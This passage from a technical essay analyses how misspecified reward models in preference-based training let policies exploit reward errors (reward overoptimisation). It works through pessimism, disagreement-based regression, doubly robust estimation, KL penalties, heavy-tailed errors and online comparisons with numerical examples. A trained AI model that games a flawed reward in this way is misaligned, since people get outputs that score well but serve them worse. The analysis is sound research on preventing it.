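Zhan and colleagues' margin ζ barely grows with the number of comparisons, so the set of plausible rewards shrinks as data accumulate. It shrinks towards the true reward if the class contains it, and otherwise towards the best-fit reward in the class.

In the earlier example with the single feature φ and comparisons of A and B only, the reference policy might give each of them half the time. With 10,000 comparisons, an average dataset then gives a 95% interval for the slope from −0.29 to 0.49. Positive slopes favour C and negative slopes favour A, so no policy is sure to beat the reference policy. The algorithm can return the reference policy, which has a gap of 0.005. With a million comparisons, every slope in the interval is positive, so the pessimistic policy picks C and loses 0.48.

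Widening the set enough prevents this. The best linear reward gets the difference in reward between any two responses wrong by at most 2ε. If two sets of log-odds differ by z, the KL divergence between the choice probabilities is at most z²/8. The best linear reward's expected log-likelihood per comparison is therefore at most ε²/2 below that of the true reward. For n comparisons, if the developer raises the margin ζ by nε²/2 plus an allowance for noise, the best linear reward stays in the set.

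The resulting guarantee follows from the definition of the policy. Let A_r(π) be the advantage of a policy π over the reference policy when rewards are r. The trained policy's worst-case advantage is at least as large as the target policy's, and the best linear reward misstates any advantage by at most 2ε. So

J(π_target) − J(π̂) ≤ max over r in the set of [A_r*(π_target) − A_r(π_target)] + 2ε.

The right-hand side includes errors on responses from the target and reference policies, but not on the trained policy's responses. Training therefore can't exploit a response whose learned reward is too high. Poor coverage of the target policy can still multiply ε.

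For the A–B comparisons, ε is 0.0285 and the enlarged set converges to slopes between −0.47 and 0.67. The algorithm returns the reference policy even with unlimited data, so the gap stays at 0.005, well within the guaranteed bound of 0.09.

Developers could do better by including every reward within ε of a linear one. The A–B comparisons then show that B beats A by 0.01 under every reward in the set, while C may be far worse than both, so the policy picks B and the gap is zero. But for text, every possible response can have its own error, which makes the worst case much harder to find.

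Either way, the developer must know an upper limit on ε in advance. In this example, assuming any ε above 0.005 would keep the policy away from C, although the proof requires 0.0285. Assuming too large a value can also lead to a worse policy. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often and the developer assumes an ε of 0.2, the set of slopes includes zero. The algorithm then gains nothing by moving away from a uniform reference policy, which has a gap of 0.163, whereas the ordinary fit would have led to a gap of 0.01. Comparisons alone can't determine the right value, because ε also depends on responses that nobody has compared.

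### Regression that ignores small disagreements

Pessimism changes how the policy uses a fitted reward, while *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) changes how the fitting is done. Covariate shift means that the inputs are distributed differently in use than in training, although the relationship being learned stays the same. Reward models face it when the policy starts to favour responses that were rare in the comparisons.

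Suppose some function in the class is within ε of the truth everywhere, and no input is more than C∞ times as common in use as in training. Even with unlimited data, the squared error of least squares in use can approach C∞ε². Amortila and colleagues show this with a class of two functions. One is slightly wrong everywhere, while the other is exactly right on most inputs and badly wrong on a few. Least squares picks the second if its average squared error in training is even slightly lower, and the inputs in use may be the ones on which it is badly wrong.

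Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, chooses the function f that minimises

max over g of the average of 1{|f(x) − g(x)| ≥ t} · [(f(x) − z)² − (g(x) − z)²],

where z is the observed outcome and t is a threshold. The indicator 1{…} is 1 when f and g differ by at least t and 0 otherwise. The method therefore compares f with every rival g, but only on the inputs where the two clearly disagree.

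Let g be the function that is within ε of the truth everywhere. Wherever f differs from g by at least 2ε, f is at least as wrong as g, so it has no small gains there to offset its large errors. With t = 3ε and unlimited data, Amortila and colleagues prove that the squared error in use is at most (3ε + ε)² + ε² = 17ε². The root-mean-square error is therefore at most about 4.1ε, however large C∞ is. This improves on the guarantee for least squares only if C∞ exceeds about 17.

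The theorem covers numerical outcomes between −1 and 1, so it also applies to choices recorded as 0 or 1, where the functions are the predicted choice probabilities. Suppose one comparison in 1,000 includes C, with A–C and B–C pairs equally common, and the developer considers two slopes, +0.05 and −0.47. Annotators pick B over A 50.25% of the time. The positive slope predicts 50.1% and the negative one 48.8%. Least squares selects the positive slope because most comparisons are A–B pairs, and the policy picks C.

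The negative slope's predictions are never off by more than 1.4 percentage points, so t is 4.3 points. On A–B pairs, the two slopes' predictions differ by only 1.3 points, and disagreement-based regression excludes those pairs. On pairs that include C, the predictions differ by more than 11 points, and the negative slope's are clearly better. The policy picks A, and the gap is 0.01.

The method has several costs:

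- The data must include the responses that matter. If nobody compares C with anything, C∞ is infinite and the method can't choose between the two slopes.
- The threshold depends on ε. Amortila and colleagues do give a version that chooses it from the data with nearly the same guarantee.
- The indicator makes the optimisation problem neither smooth nor convex, and they say that it does not appear tractable.
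- The constants are large. To guarantee the right slope with 95% probability, the theorem needs about 14 million comparisons in this example. By a normal approximation, about 140,000 would be enough.

Amortila and colleagues also apply the method to planning over many steps from a fixed dataset. If every state and action that a policy might reach is common enough in the data, the loss falls from order ε√C/(1 − γ) to order ε/(1 − γ). Here γ is now the discount factor, and C is the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. The earlier lower bounds, in which a factor such as √d is unavoidable, still hold because they assume only that the data cover the feature directions. Linear models are attractive because they can work with this weaker coverage, but the weaker coverage also allows a small error to grow.

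### When one of two models is right

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose an algorithm that uses two models, one of people's preferences and one of the reference policy that produced the responses. If either model is correct, the algorithm is consistent, meaning that its error vanishes as the data grow. They report that it outperforms existing methods in theory and in practice.

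Doubly robust estimators generally start with a model's prediction and correct it with weighted data. For preferences, we can construct one as follows. Suppose both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, and let ĝ(y, y′) be the predicted probability that people choose y over y′. To estimate how often the responses of a policy π would beat those in the data, add together

- the average of ĝ(y, y′), with y from π and y′ from the data
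- the average over the real comparisons of [π(y)/π_ref(y)] · (Z − ĝ(y, y′)), where Z is 1 if the annotator chose y.

If the preference model is right, the second average is zero whatever the weights are. If the reference policy is right, the weights make the real comparisons representative of π, and the correction removes the model's error exactly. Under Bradley-Terry, the response that wins most often against a fixed set of opponents also has the highest reward, so the developer can train the policy to maximise this estimate.

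Suppose the reference policy gives A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time, and the preference model uses the misleading slope of +0.1. The model predicts that C would win 52.3% of its comparisons. With unlimited data, the correction lowers this to the true 38.5% and gives estimates of 50.0% for A and 50.2% for B. The policy therefore picks B, even though the preference model is linear and wrong.

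If the reward is misspecified, the guarantee depends entirely on the reference policy. A developer who generated the responses can compute their probabilities, but these are harder to obtain for a dataset such as PRISM, which mixes responses from several models. Rare responses also get large weights. In the example, each comparison of C has a weight of 100, and with 10,000 comparisons the standard error of C's estimated win rate is about 5 percentage points. If the reference policy gave C once in 10,000 responses, the standard error would be about 49 points. If it never gave C, the correction would be impossible.

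### Staying close to the reference policy

Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers can introduce pessimism by regularising the policy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The KL penalty does this without requiring developers to construct a set of plausible rewards. The trained policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/τ), so if the learned rewards span a range R, no response becomes more than e^(R/τ) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and the KL divergence from that policy is at most R²/(8τ²).

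By Pinsker's inequality, training then moves at most R/(4τ) of the total probability. The average true reward can therefore fall below the reference policy's by at most R/(4τ) times the range of the true rewards. This bound holds even if the true reward is far from linear, and the developer doesn't need to know ε.

After training on A–B comparisons, R is 0.1. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the average true reward can fall by at most 0.012, and it actually falls by 0.010. With τ = 0.1, the limit is 0.12 and the actual fall is 0.11. With τ = 0.01, the limit exceeds the whole range of rewards, and the policy almost always gives C.

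However, the policy also keeps the reference policy's faults. With τ = 1, the gap is still 0.17. The penalty works better when the reference policy is good. If the reference policy gives C only 1% of the time, training with τ = 0.1 raises this to 2.5%, and the gap is 0.017. But with τ = 0.01, training raises it to 99%.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* makes the effect of a misspecified reward explicit. When the learned reward mixes acceptability q with a spurious component s, as αq + (1 − α)s, the trained policy is proportional to

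π_ref · exp(αq/τ) · exp((1 − α)s/τ).

The spurious component enters as an exponential factor of its own, and lowering τ strengthens it along with the true one. The paper gives an example with three outputs and α = 0.6:

| Output | Reference probability | Acceptability q | Spurious score s | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

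Under the reference policy, the learned reward is positively correlated with acceptability, and the average acceptability is 0.743. As τ approaches zero, the policy gives only output 3 and acceptability falls to 0.4. The values in between follow from the formula:

| τ | Probability of output 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.86 |
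| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.40 |

At τ = 0.01, the true component multiplies the odds of output 1 over output 3 by e³⁰, but the spurious component multiplies the reverse odds by e³². A moderate penalty makes the flawed reward useful, and training does harm only when τ is below about 0.008. Zhu and colleagues cite a similar pattern that Gao and colleagues observed in 2022, in which the true reward first rises and then falls during training. The learned reward keeps rising, so the developer can't use it to locate the turning point.

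In some cases no value of τ is safe. Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that the penalty can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size increases. Suppose the reward model overrates a response by more than t with probability 1/t², and that these errors are independent of the response's quality. A policy that gives only responses overrated by more than t has a KL divergence of 2 log t. For t = 1,000 this is about 14, while the learned reward rises by about 2,000. The gain grows faster than the penalty as t increases, so for any τ, training favours responses with ever larger errors, and the true reward does not improve.

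With normally distributed errors, the divergence would grow roughly as t²/2, and the penalty would eventually outweigh the gain. Zhu and colleagues' caps on the features and weights also rule out infinite errors, but they offer little protection if the capped rewards can still be very large compared with τ.

### Comparisons from the current policy

The repairs so far assume a fixed dataset. If developers keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, as in online DPO, the best-fit parameter changes too.

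The A–B comparisons produce a slope of +0.1. With that slope, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the policy gives C 56% of the time, so about half of the pairs sampled from it compare C with A or B. A slope fitted to these pairs alone would be −0.50. If the developer adds them to the old data, the slope becomes negative with about one new comparison for every 200 old ones. The policy then mostly gives A and B.

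With τ = 0.01, the policy gives C so often that only about one pair in 3,000 contains C and a different answer. Enough of these pairs would still give a slope of −0.51. But the policy would then switch almost entirely to A, and the next round would contain hardly any comparisons with C. If the developer used only that round's data for the next fit, the slope would return to +0.1 and the policy would return to C. Training could alternate between A and C indefinitely.

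Pairing each of the policy's responses with one from the uniform reference policy prevents this cycle because it keeps comparisons with C common. The slope settles at about −0.46 and the policy continues to output A, so the gap stays at 0.01.

*Human-in-the-loop* (2022) proves a guarantee for learning from preferences while acting. Its algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning, is optimistic, whereas Zhan and colleagues' algorithm is pessimistic. Optimism makes sense when a learner can get feedback on what it tries, because comparisons involving a bad choice help correct it. The function classes can be very general, but the paper assumes that they contain the true preference function and the true dynamics of the environment. The system also has to produce some bad responses for people to judge, which may be unacceptable when the responses are actions with real consequences.
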